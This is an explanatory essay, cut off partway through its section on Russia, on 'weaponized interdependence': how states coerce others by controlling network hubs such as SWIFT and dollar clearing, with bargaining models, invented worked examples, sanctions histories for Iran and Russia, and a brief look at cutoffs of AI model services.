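# Weaponized interdependence: coercion through cutoffs of technology services, from SWIFT and GPS to advanced AI

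## What is weaponized interdependence?

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its control over the hubs of a shared network to coerce or observe those who depend on the network. A hub is a point through which so much traffic passes that most users cannot easily avoid it, such as a clearing house for payments or a cluster of data centres that hosts much of the web. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) named the practice in *Weaponized Interdependence* and set out the conditions under which a state can engage in it. They build on older work about trade between pairs of countries, but also dispute some of it.

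In an invented example, two small countries, Northland and Southland, clear their card payments through a company in a third country, Westland. Northland and Southland are dependent states, because each relies on a service that another jurisdiction controls. Westland, which has legal authority over the company, is the controlling state. Westland orders the company to stop serving both countries, and each loses $100 million of business a month. Northland has an old domestic system that it can revive in three months for $50 million, and from then on the clumsier service costs it $5 million a month. Southland has no such system. In the first month the two seem about equally hurt. After a year Northland has lost $395 million (three months at $100 million, $50 million to revive the old system, and nine months at $5 million), and Southland has lost $1.2 billion. In the second year Northland loses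 $60 million and Southland loses another $1.2 billion. The company loses perhaps $5 million a month in fees from each country.

A withdrawal of this kind is called a cutoff, whether a state orders it or the provider decides on it alone. Northland and Southland differ in their outside option, the best alternative a state has once the service is gone. Westland can plausibly demand far more from Southland than from Northland, though calculating how much requires a formal model of the bargaining.

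### Power from the ability to interrupt

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives a state power because the state can interrupt it, which he called the "influence effect". Eichengreen recounts that the book, which almost nobody noticed when it came out, showed how a dominant state could structure its trade so that disruptions would hurt its partners. Westland has this kind of power in the example because the fees matter little to it, while the service matters a great deal to its customers. A government could create such a position on purpose by keeping the price so low that nobody bothers to maintain an alternative.

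The difference between Northland's first month and its second year matches a standard distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability, set out in *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in the 1970s. Sensitivity is a country's liability to costs from outside before it has changed its policies, and vulnerability is its liability to costs that persist after it has changed them. The book gives the example of two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum. Both are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, only the second is highly vulnerable.

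A high import share therefore doesn't by itself show that a country is vulnerable. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, but Keohane and Nye point out that this figure shows nothing about American vulnerability until someone works out how much money and time substitutes would require. In their grain example, Soviet purchases between 1972 and 1975 pushed up American grain prices, so each country was sensitive to the other. But without the sales, the United States could store its grain, let domestic prices fall or give more food aid, while the main Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. That gave Washington a bargaining tool, as long as the government kept control of the policy from interest groups that wanted the sales. The theory of hubs includes a more general version of this condition.

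Keohane and Nye were wary of equating such advantages with power. They note that much of the potential to hurt is lost in bargaining before it produces a concession, and that manipulation invites counterstrategies. Their starkest example is the US embargo against Japan in 1940–41, which Japan answered by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. Nye (2019) gives the milder example of President Nixon's restriction of American soybean exports, in which a short-term gain became a long-term loss.

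### How hubs form

Most of these examples involve two countries and a commodity, but Farrell and Newman begin with the shape of the network that connects everyone. In network theory, a node is an actor or location (a bank, an internet exchange), a tie is a connection between two nodes, and a node's degree is the number of its ties. If ties were spread evenly, no actor would have much power over another. Farrell and Newman argue that ties are rarely spread evenly, for several reasons that reinforce one another.

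One reason is preferential attachment. As a network grows, newcomers are somewhat more likely to link to nodes that already have many ties. In the simplest mathematical version, a newcomer's chance of picking a node is proportional to that node's number of ties, so a bank with forty ties is forty times as likely to gain the next one as a bank with one. After thousands of arrivals, a few nodes have a large share of all connections. Network effects add to this concentration. A messaging service, for example, is worth more to each user the more users it has. Well-connected nodes also learn more from what passes through them, which gives others a further reason to connect. Lock-in then makes a hub hard to replace, because a user who dislikes it gains little by leaving alone, and a challenger has to persuade many users to move together, even if its product is better.

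The history of SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) fits this account closely. SWIFT is a cooperative, headquartered near Brussels, that carries the messages banks use to instruct one another to make payments. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own messaging system, and rival banks, worried about becoming dependent on that system, built SWIFT instead. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when roughly 500 firms in 22 countries used it. In 1997 the European Commission judged SWIFT a monopoly and tried to curb it by pressing it to open its membership, but still more banks then joined, which made SWIFT more central. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through it, and the system built to avoid dependence on one American bank had itself become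 a hub.

The internet took longer to centralise, and its designers had intended it to be decentralised. Still, Farrell and Newman report that 97 percent of intercontinental traffic runs over about 300 cables, and that a handful of American companies handle a huge fraction of the world's data. They also cite an estimate that 70 percent of global web traffic goes through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. That estimate deserves some caution because the headline of their source, a magazine article, attributes the share to a whole county rather than to Amazon alone.

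In these cases, firms built central hubs to cut costs, increase scale or gain a semi-monopoly, not to serve foreign policy. In an interview for Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), Newman said private actors created hubs for economic returns and the security consequences came later. The state with authority over a hub can then use it as an instrument of foreign policy.

### Two conditions, two effects

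Farrell and Newman set two conditions for a state to use a network hub coercively. It needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and it needs domestic institutions that permit the intended use. That means having suitable laws, agencies with the expertise to apply them, and no norm or lobby strong enough to block them. Because most hubs are in large advanced economies, only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China meet the first condition. Where several states share authority over a hub, they may have to act together. The second condition narrows the list further, and which states meet it varies by sector. The EU had jurisdiction over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, the agency that administers American sanctions. Farrell and Newman find that the EU used SWIFT coercively only when its members agreed unanimously under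 American prodding.

A state that meets both conditions can exploit two effects. The panopticon effect is the power to learn about others from what passes through a hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny or penalise others' use of a hub. Neither effect is wholly new. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the cables, finance and insurance of world trade. This let its planners see where strategic goods were going, and they drew up plans to use the same systems to disrupt adversaries' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

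A state can meet one of the two conditions without the other, so the theory predicts different results for different networks. For financial messaging, Farrell and Newman expected the United States and its allies to manage both surveillance and exclusion, so long as they agreed, because between them they had jurisdiction over SWIFT and the legal means to compel it. This matches the record. SWIFT gave data to the US Treasury after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under EU rules. For the internet, they expected the United States to be much better at surveillance than exclusion. It could monitor communications with or without its allies' consent, because the companies and cables were on its territory and the law let its agencies demand records. But it had committed itself to keeping online commerce largely free of government control, and it lacked institutions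 that could oblige technology companies to shut other states out.

Two cases are thin support, and Farrell and Newman call their study a "plausibility probe". They chose both cases knowing how they had turned out. They also offer a rival explanation for the internet case. Administrations from Clinton to Obama believed that an open internet served American interests, so American restraint may have reflected what Washington wanted as much as what it could do. Only a case in which the government wanted to exclude foreigners could separate the two explanations. One such case came in June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off access to one of its most advanced models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

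### What hub power is not

Weaponized interdependence is different from the power of a large market, which lets a state refuse foreigners access to its own buyers. Newman told the Wilson Quarterly that China and Japan have big markets too, but in many areas lack America's hold over global networks. He also points out that when authority over the stock markets of Germany, France and Britain moved from national capitals to the EU, the markets did not grow, but a single regulator could now exclude a firm from a larger territory.

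Hub power also differs from dependence between two parties. Suppose Westland stops buying from Southland. Southland loses one customer and looks for others. But if Westland controls the system through which Southland collects money from everyone, it can block Southland's sales even to countries that have no quarrel with either of them. Farrell and Newman argue similarly that in the case of Iran, the targets could have turned to other financial partners if the United States and the EU had been able to close only their own markets.

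Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a test of Hirschman's ideas by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang, who measured how much power a country can gain by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. This result is compatible with Farrell and Newman's theory, because Liu and Yang measured leverage from trade, and the American advantages that Farrell and Newman describe lie in payments and data.

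### Do networks disperse power?

Liberal scholars of international relations, by contrast, expect globalisation to make dependence between states more even. Keohane and Nye argue that the United States may look like the hub of the world's networks to a first approximation, but that there are many possible hubs, most dependence runs in both directions, and asymmetries should shrink as new connections fill the gaps. Anne-Marie Slaughter, also a liberal, pictures a web with countless paths between any two points, in which influence comes from working with others ("power with") rather than dominating them ("power over"). Nye adds that entanglement restrains states because an attack on a shared system also damages the attacker.

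Farrell and Newman reply that the asymmetries persisted. Finance and the internet were supposed to be the most decentralised parts of the world economy, but both moved towards a hub-and-spoke structure. The growth of SWIFT is hard to reconcile with the idea that asymmetries fade on their own. The evidence up to 2019 favours Farrell and Newman's view.

They accept, however, that a hub's power can erode over time, describing hubs as "enduring, but not immutable". States stay in a network only while leaving would be worse than remaining, and each use of coercion changes that balance. China kept out American internet platforms and grew its own, but it used state power in a way that small states and liberal democracies would struggle to copy. Farrell and Newman think the greatest danger to American hubs would be allies leaving, because allies are best placed to build alternatives. The theory also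 does not apply to every market. Oil, for example, has enough sellers and buyers that no single point controls it. Keohane and Nye took a similar position in 2025. In *The End of the Long American Century*, which Kritik Bakış reposted, they grant that asymmetry gives Washington leverage over Beijing and argue that President Trump's assault on interdependence undercuts the foundation of American power. The remaining dispute is largely about how many years a dependent state needs to get out, and how much a controlling state can extract in the meantime.

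### How a cutoff happens

A controlling state can cause a cutoff through financial sanctions, which forbid dealings with a named target. Secondary sanctions penalise third parties for dealing with that target. When the United States reimposed penalties on Iran in 2018, many of them applied to foreign firms with no presence in America. Those firms still had reason to comply, because they needed the American-centred financial system more than they needed Iranian customers.

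Export controls require suppliers to get government permission before providing specified goods, software or technology to foreign persons, so a government can block the supply by withholding a licence. They were designed for physical shipments, but they can also cover remote access to something that stays on the provider's premises.

Finally, the provider may decide on its own to cut off service. Its reasons may be commercial or ethical, or it may be overcomplying, which means withdrawing more service than the law requires to avoid legal risk. Outsiders can find it very hard to establish the provider's motive. In 2018, under threat of American sanctions that the EU opposed, SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions and said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Such cases make it hard for a dependent state to know whom to persuade if it hopes to prevent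 a cutoff.

Whichever route a cutoff takes, it hurts sooner when it stops a service than when it stops goods. A country that has bought generators keeps them after an embargo and feels the loss as parts wear out. A country with oil in storage can use it while looking for other sellers. A service can't be stored, because the provider produces it as it is used. If Northland had been importing something storable and had three months' supply in its warehouses, its first-year loss would fall from $395 million to $95 million, since the stock would last exactly until the old system was running. The same supply would only delay the damage to Southland, leaving a loss of $900 million. In Keohane and Nye's terms, a country cut off from a service has no stock to give it time to change its policies before the costs arrive.

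AI companies mostly sell services of this kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its owner usually keeps it on computers that the owner controls. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and when the provider stops doing this for a customer, the customer has nothing left to use. According to *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026), a Spectator Australia opinion piece hostile to the order, the US Commerce Secretary's letter about foreign users reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. The company announced the same day that it would "abruptly disable" the models for everyone, according to a Reuters report reproduced on the blog West Coast Stat Views.

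An open-weight model is more like the generators. Its developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights) so others can run it on their own computers, and a later order to the developer does not erase the copies. The owner of a copy still needs chips and electricity, and gets improvements only if somebody keeps publishing them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, could reach dependent states either as a service that a provider can switch off or as weights that the states already hold.

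## How much can a supplier extract by threatening a cutoff?

Suppose Westland threatens to cut off its two neighbours unless they remove a rival country's equipment from their telephone networks, which would cost each of them $300 million. Each government thinks that if it refuses, there is an even chance of a year-long cutoff. Southland would lose $1.2 billion from a cutoff, so its expected loss from refusing is $600 million and it should comply. Northland would lose $395 million, so its expected loss is only $197.5 million and it should refuse.

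In general, a dependent state complies when C < p × L, where C is the cost of meeting the demand, p is the probability that refusal brings a cutoff, and L is the loss from the cutoff. Westland can therefore demand concessions that cost Southland up to $600 million and Northland up to $197.5 million. If the cutoff would last two years, Southland's limit doubles to $1.2 billion, while Northland's rises only to $227.5 million, because its old system would be running by then.

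The most Southland will concede depends on how much refusing raises the risk of a cutoff. If it sees a 20 percent chance that Westland will cut it off even after it complies, its limit falls to $360 million (30 percent of $1.2 billion). If the risk is 50 percent either way, Southland has no reason to concede anything. A threat works only if the target believes the supplier's promise to keep the service running in return for compliance, so a supplier known for arbitrary cutoffs can extract less than a reliable one.

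### Would Westland really do it?

Westland's company earns $60 million a year in fees from Southland, and a cutoff would forfeit them. The threat is credible only if carrying it out costs Westland less than backing down. Backing down costs nothing immediately, but other customers may conclude that they can ignore Westland too. If Westland expects to lose $100 million in concessions from them, it will carry out the cutoff. If it expects to lose only $30 million, it won't, and if Southland can work this out, it will refuse the demand, however badly a cutoff would hurt it.

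When both governments know all these numbers, Westland asks for something just inside Southland's limit, Southland agrees, and the service never stops. An actual cutoff therefore suggests that one side misjudged the other, or that the supplier wanted to deny the service rather than trade it for a concession. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) cites the Suez crisis as an example of a successful threat. The United States threatened to withdraw its support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack. Britain feared a currency crisis and pulled its troops out of the canal zone.

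Drezner (2003) concluded in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, so a list of imposed sanctions will understate how often coercion works. These successes are also hard to count, since a government that gives in quietly has little reason to publicise it.

### Where the power comes from

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this kind of bargaining in the world economy. One country, the hegemon, can threaten to deny foreign firms the inputs it controls. Governments first set taxes, subsidies and restrictions for their own firms. Then, before production begins, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which the firm loses access unless it meets a demand.

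A firm that accepts the hegemon's demand earns its full profits minus the cost of the demand. A firm that refuses earns its outside option, the profits it can make with its remaining inputs. The firm accepts only if accepting leaves it at least as well off as refusing, which Clayton and colleagues call the participation constraint and which is the compliance condition with p set to 1. The hegemon's power over the firm is the gap between the firm's profits with and without access, before any demand. Because the hegemon makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it takes the whole gap, and the firm ends up no better off than if it had lost access. A firm that could make counter-offers would presumably keep part of the gap.

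The model can treat the cutoff as certain because each firm is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by excluding it. This assumption is reasonable for one bank among thousands, but much less so for an entire country whose lost business would hurt the supplier.

The hegemon can widen the gap by making its input more attractive or by making the alternatives worse. It may therefore want to keep its prices low enough to discourage alternatives, contrary to the textbook advice that a large exporter should raise them. In one version of the model, the hegemon sells below cost when a political concession is worth more to it than the target loses by making it.

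A hegemon also has to choose whom to threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares pressure on firms with pressure on their government, using the example of an American attempt to make a small European country give up equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The same reasoning applies to Southland. Suppose 100 of its firms use both Westland's software, worth $2 million a year to each, and the rival's equipment. The equipment is worth $3 million to each firm if all of them use it, but only $1 million if the others have dropped it. Westland tells every firm to give up the equipment or lose the software. A firm that expects the others to give in will also give in, losing equipment then worth $1 million to keep software worth $2 million. A government deciding for all of them would refuse, because the equipment is worth $300 million to the firms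 together and the software $200 million.

So Westland can get what it wants by threatening the firms individually, even though threatening their government failed, at least if the firms expect one another to yield. If each firm trusted the others to hold out, it would refuse, because it would lose $3 million by yielding and only $2 million by refusing. Threatening the government works better when the firms that need Westland are not the ones whose behaviour it wants to change. If a separate industry would lose $150 million without Westland's software, the government would lose $350 million in total by refusing, so it gives up the equipment.

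### Scale, protection and fragmentation

Economies of scale make integration worth more and also make it more dangerous, because they leave the alternatives too small to be good substitutes.

Suppose ten countries can join Westland's payment system, and each member gains $10 million a year for every country that uses it, itself included. If all ten join, each gains $100 million. A national system is worth $60 million to a country whose banks all use it, but only $30 million once most of them have moved to Westland's. Westland can then demand $70 million from each member, the difference between $100 million and $30 million, which leaves each member with $30 million. A government that expects this demand does better to ban Westland's system from the start and keep the $60 million.

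The ban is an example of what Clayton and colleagues call anti-coercion policy, which a government adopts in advance to change what the hegemon can later demand. Subsidies for a domestic alternative are another example. But each government considers only its own position. Every country that leaves costs each remaining member $10 million a year, which gives the others more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". When all ten have left, each has $60 million instead of the $100 million that was available.

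In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every country cuts itself off completely from the hegemon's financial services, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody could make threats. They call this result stark, and in their general model countries only tend toward cutting themselves off. The best anti-coercion policy in the model is to do nothing unless intervention can shift the wider economy, for instance by giving a domestic industry enough scale to become a usable substitute.

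### Estimates for the United States and China

Clayton and colleagues measure a hegemon's power over a country by how much profit the country's firms would lose if the hegemon withheld its exports. They use 2019 data on trade and domestic production, and calculate the losses both for each hegemon alone and for a coalition. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and several others. The table shows some of their results in hundredths of a log point, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small.

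| Who makes the threat | Target | Loss from goods and other services | Loss from finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mexico | 10.0 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| United States | United Arab Emirates | 1.9 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| United States | China | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| China | Vietnam | 6.7 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| China | Mexico | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| China | United States | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| American coalition | Mexico | 17.4 | 8.2 | 25.7 |
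| American coalition | United Arab Emirates | 10.6 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| American coalition | China | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

These losses are percentages of profits, not of national income. In one version of the calibration, profits are a fifth of income, so Vietnam's loss of 6.8 percent of profits would be about 1.4 percent of income.

China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing, with Singapore the main exception. The American result is less clear-cut than Clayton and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that US power "relies on financial services". Of the 36 countries they list for the United States acting alone, only four would lose more from a financial cutoff than from the loss of everything else. Their results better support the claim in their conclusion, that finance supplies an outsized share of American power. Finance takes on average only about 5 percent of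 a country's spending on inputs, yet accounts for more than a quarter of American power over Mexico.

The financial estimates are also the less reliable ones, because they depend on how easily customers can replace one country's financial services with another's, which economists have trouble measuring. If the substitutes were moderately better than Clayton and colleagues assume, American financial power would be much smaller. Their assumptions also imply an unlimited loss for a country that loses all foreign finance, so the figures for near-total control are the least reliable.

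### Why the last few percent matter so much

Allies greatly increase American financial power, because power grows disproportionately as a supplier approaches full control of an input. American power over the United Arab Emirates, for example, rises from 4.6 to 26.6 when the United States and its allies act together.

The basic formula concerns the basket of foreign suppliers from which a country buys. Let ω be the hegemon's share of spending on that basket, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. At σ = 4, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 4 percent. If σ is constant, the price index of the basket, raised to the power 1 − σ, is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term is proportional to that supplier's share. Removing the hegemon leaves a fraction 1 − ω of the sum.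 The logarithm of the price index therefore rises by

−ln(1 − ω) / (σ − 1).

The next table shows the results for σ = 4, an illustrative value, and for the values that Clayton and colleagues use, 6 for goods and 1.78 for finance. The last three columns give the basket's price after the cutoff as a multiple of its price before.

| Hegemon's share ω | Log rise at σ = 4 | Price multiple at σ = 4 | At σ = 6 (goods) | At σ = 1.78 (finance) |
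|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 366 |

If other suppliers expand from 1 percent of the basket to 10 percent, the log rise at σ = 4 falls from 1.54 to 0.77. It halves for any σ because 0.01 is the square of 0.1. If the supplier has only half the market, losing the same nine percentage points lowers the log rise only from 0.23 to 0.18. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much of their security at little economic cost by diversifying in a few critical inputs and leaving the rest of their trade alone.

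The halving applies only to the foreign basket. Domestic suppliers limit the harm from a cutoff, so better foreign alternatives matter somewhat less for the sector as a whole. If foreign suppliers account for 80 percent of a sector's spending and the elasticity between domestic and foreign supplies is 2 (Clayton and colleagues set it at half of σ), better foreign alternatives reduce the log rise in the whole sector's costs by 43 percent, from 0.99 to 0.56. The effect on the economy also depends on how much of the country's spending goes to the sector.

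A more serious assumption is that alternative suppliers can expand. The formula holds prices constant, so it assumes that a supplier with 10 percent of the market can serve every customer who turns to it at the old price. That is plausible when the country losing access is small, but much less so when many countries lose access at once or the alternative supplier has no spare capacity. The formula also assumes that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases, so it leaves out the disruption of the first weeks. Finally, it fails at ω = 1, where the price becomes infinite, which matters for any service with a single supplier, as AGI might be.

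Clayton and colleagues illustrate the effect with Russia, which began to reduce its financial dependence after the 2014 sanctions. In their preferred data, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 percent to 84 percent, and they estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. By their formula, the fall in share alone would have cut that power by about a third, and the rest of the decline came from Russia spending less on foreign finance overall. They acknowledge that the evidence is weak, because the series fills gaps with estimates and another dataset shows the coalition's share nearly stable.

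### Why a target may refuse a deal that looks good

In the model, a target accepts any offer that leaves it no worse off than a cutoff would. Drezner argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments also think about future disputes. A concession can strengthen an adversary and give the government that made it a reputation for yielding under pressure.

Suppose Westland now makes a demand that would cost Southland $500 million, less than the $600 million average cost of refusing. Southland also believes that complying would cost it another $400 million if the two countries clash again. If the chance of another clash is 50 percent, complying costs an average of $700 million, so Southland should refuse. If the two are allies and the chance is only 10 percent, the average falls to $540 million and Southland should comply.

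Expected conflict has the opposite effect on the country making the threat, which becomes more willing to accept losses in order to coerce. This explains the paradox in Drezner's title, that countries often sanction adversaries but rarely win concessions from them, and hesitate to sanction allies even though doing so can win a lot. In an earlier article, *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), he reported statistical tests that strongly supported this argument. He also argued that a country expecting few conflicts makes threats only when they would do it little harm and hurt the target badly. Sanctions between allies may therefore have a better record partly because allies choose easier cases.

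Drezner's argument makes the estimates of Clayton and colleagues look like ceilings on what a supplier can extract, especially from a rival. In *How not to sanction*, he points to Iraq between the two Gulf wars and Iran after 2018, which both suffered crippling costs without making observable concessions. (How often sanctions succeed overall is a separate question, which needs a larger set of cases.)

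### Gaining by demanding less

A supplier can sometimes collect more by limiting what it may demand. In the payments example, if Westland tries to take $70 million from each country, it drives all ten away and collects nothing. If it binds itself to take no more than a fifth of each member's $100 million, every country keeps $80 million, more than the $60 million it would get from a national system. All ten then join, and Westland collects $200 million a year.

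Clayton and colleagues prove a similar result for their basic model, showing that if the hegemon commits to taking a small enough fraction, both it and the other countries are better off than under unlimited coercion. They suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can provide this commitment, so a powerful country may want rules that constrain only itself. They also suggest that weaker commitment to such rules in Xi's China and Trump's America may help explain the recent increase in economic threats.

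The model assumes, though, that the hegemon can bind itself to its promise, which is hard to do. Once the ten countries have joined and their national systems have declined, Westland could break its promise and take $70 million from each instead of $20 million. A country that joins ends up with $80 million if Westland keeps its word and $30 million if it doesn't, compared with a certain $60 million if it stays out. It should join only if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is below 40 percent.

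## What did exclusion from SWIFT do to Iran and Russia?

Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012, regained it in 2016 and lost it again in 2018. The EU began cutting off Russian banks in March 2022, and in November 2026 it was still proposing to add more. The effects of these cutoffs are hard to isolate because both countries lost much more than a messaging service at around the same time.

### What SWIFT carries

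SWIFT carries instructions between banks, which then move the money between accounts. Suppose a Brazilian importer owes an Indian factory $1 million. The importer's bank in São Paulo keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, known as its correspondent bank, and the factory's bank in Mumbai keeps one at a different New York bank. The São Paulo bank charges the importer and sends a SWIFT message asking its correspondent to pay. The correspondent deducts $1 million from the São Paulo bank's account and sends it through the American domestic payment system to the Mumbai bank's correspondent, so the dollars stay in New York. The Mumbai bank learns from another message that its account has grown by $1 million, and pays the factory in rupees.

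If the São Paulo bank lost access to SWIFT, it could still send its instructions by email, telephone or encrypted telegram, but each payment would take more work and carry more risk of error. Before SWIFT, banks used telex, a network of teleprinters with no standard message format. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) reports that one cross-border payment often took more than ten telex messages. SWIFT replaced these with standard formats that computers can read, and by 2020 it carried about 38 million messages a day. Most countries have since shut down their telex services, so a bank that leaves SWIFT can't simply go back to telex.

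### Who controls it

The member institutions own SWIFT and elect its board of 25 directors. Central banks from the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, oversee it, and the National Bank of Belgium (2024) leads them because SWIFT is based in Belgium. The overseers check that the network is secure and reliable, and mostly use persuasion to get changes made. Laws govern who may use the network. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so an EU regulation can forbid it to serve a particular bank.

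SWIFT says it "has no authority to make sanctions decisions" and only follows EU rules. Its record mostly supports this. In 2004 it refused to disconnect banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers because no EU law required it to. In 2014 it objected when the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution urging member states to exclude Russia. But in 2017, a week after Belgium stopped it from serving North Korean banks that were under UN sanctions, SWIFT disconnected the remaining North Korean banks, though neither Belgian nor EU law required it to. It said these banks no longer met its operating criteria but, according to Cipriani and colleagues, did not explain what they had done wrong.

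### Dollar clearing and secondary sanctions

In the Brazilian example, the US government can stop the payment without using SWIFT by forbidding New York banks to hold an account for the São Paulo bank. That bank then can't settle the payment in dollars, even if it can still send messages over SWIFT. Control over dollar clearing, the settlement of dollar payments through American banks, is therefore often more powerful than control over SWIFT. At the end of 2020, the dollar made up 39 percent of the value of payments sent over SWIFT and the euro 37 percent, but in trade finance the dollar's share was 86 percent and the euro's 7 percent.

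Secondary sanctions use the same leverage against banks that have no American owners. Suppose a Turkish bank earns $2 million a year from Iranian customers and $200 million from business that requires an account in New York. Washington threatens to close the account unless the bank drops its Iranian customers. By the compliance condition C < p × L, the bank should comply if it thinks refusing carries more than a 1 percent chance of losing the account, whether or not Turkish law allows the Iranian business.

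A bank will also refuse a legal payment, such as one for medicine, if checking that it is legal costs more than the fee. Banks were already ending costly correspondent relationships. The number of active correspondent banks fell by roughly 22 percent between 2011 and 2019, and Cipriani and colleagues attribute the decline to low profits and the cost of complying with rules on money laundering and terrorist finance.

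### Iran, 2012 to 2018

Farrell and Newman report that 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group founded by prominent American diplomats, publicly accused SWIFT of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee approved a provision that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT. SWIFT replied that it would act once the EU had clarified the law. On 15 March the EU prohibited messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, including the central bank, and SWIFT scheduled their disconnection for 16.00 GMT on 17 March. FDD (2015), a Washington think tank, describes Iran as the first country expelled from the system, although the EU rule covered only the listed banks.

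The EU acted at American urging, but Farrell and Newman suggest that the United States might have struggled to act alone against united European opposition, because SWIFT is based in Europe.

The events of 2018 cast doubt on that judgement. SWIFT had reconnected Iranian banks in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers and the EU. When President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, his administration gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the banks that were again under American sanctions, or face sanctions itself. SWIFT disconnected them when the six months ended, despite European objections and although no EU law required it.

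Carrying out the American threat to sanction SWIFT could have disrupted payments around the world, including those of American banks. The Atlantic Council argued at the time that such sanctions would probably do more harm than good. SWIFT may have believed the threat anyway, or it may have found even a small risk unacceptable because its owners include many banks with accounts in New York. The EU had legal authority over SWIFT but could not use it to keep the service running. Like the Huawei example in the previous section, this suggests that threatening firms can work even when their government would refuse.

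### How much of Iran's loss came from SWIFT?

Iran's crude exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2014, but it is impossible to tell from this fall alone how much the loss of SWIFT contributed, because other sanctions were also restricting oil sales. The EU's ban on Iranian oil took full effect on 1 July 2012, less than four months after the disconnection, and the United States was threatening foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil. A Greek refinery that stopped buying because of the EU ban, for example, might have stopped even without it because of the payment problem.

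The second cutoff, in 2018, gives slightly better evidence. The EU did not ban Iranian oil that time, but Iran's exports again fell steeply, so an EU embargo was not necessary for a large drop. Secondary sanctions and the SWIFT disconnection began together, however, so their effects are still hard to separate. Iran later rebuilt much of its oil trade, mainly through sales to China, while its banks were still disconnected. Exclusion from SWIFT evidently doesn't stop oil sales when a large buyer is willing to find another way to pay.

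Europe's attempt to build such a way to pay helps separate the two effects. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX (the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges), which let companies trade with Iran without SWIFT. It matched payments so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. If a German company sold €1 million of medical equipment to an Iranian hospital, and a French company bought €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian exporter, the French buyer would pay the German seller and the hospital would pay the pistachio exporter. But if Iran bought more from Europe than it sold, somebody still had to send the difference, which was a serious weakness once European companies had stopped buying Iranian oil.

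INSTEX completed its first transaction in March 2020, for medical equipment to fight COVID-19. Cipriani and colleagues found it still largely unused almost three years later, and its European owners closed it in 2023. Companies stayed away even though INSTEX removed the need for SWIFT, which suggests that the continuing threat of American sanctions deterred them more than the lack of a messaging system did. This evidence is weak, however, because INSTEX handled only humanitarian trade, which was too small to attract many companies.

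The first cutoff was part of an effort to contain Iran's nuclear programme, and the sanctions as a whole probably helped to do that, at least for a few years. Farrell and Newman describe removal of the SWIFT ban as a top Iranian priority in the talks. They quote the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, who said in July 2015 that the deal depended on whether the United States wanted to lift its sanctions. But the EU imposed the SWIFT ban, so his remark is better evidence that sanctions in general mattered. The renewed pressure after 2018 was meant to win a stricter deal, but Drezner lists it among sanctions that won no observable concessions.

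### Russia, one group of banks at a time

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Commission, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy promised to remove certain Russian banks from SWIFT. Their stated aim was to disconnect these banks from the international financial system and "harm their ability to operate globally" (The National, 2022). The French finance minister had just called exclusion a "financial nuclear weapon" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022), but the allies used it sparingly. On 1 March the EU named seven of Russia's several hundred banks, including VTB, the country's second-largest, and SWIFT disconnected them on 12 March.

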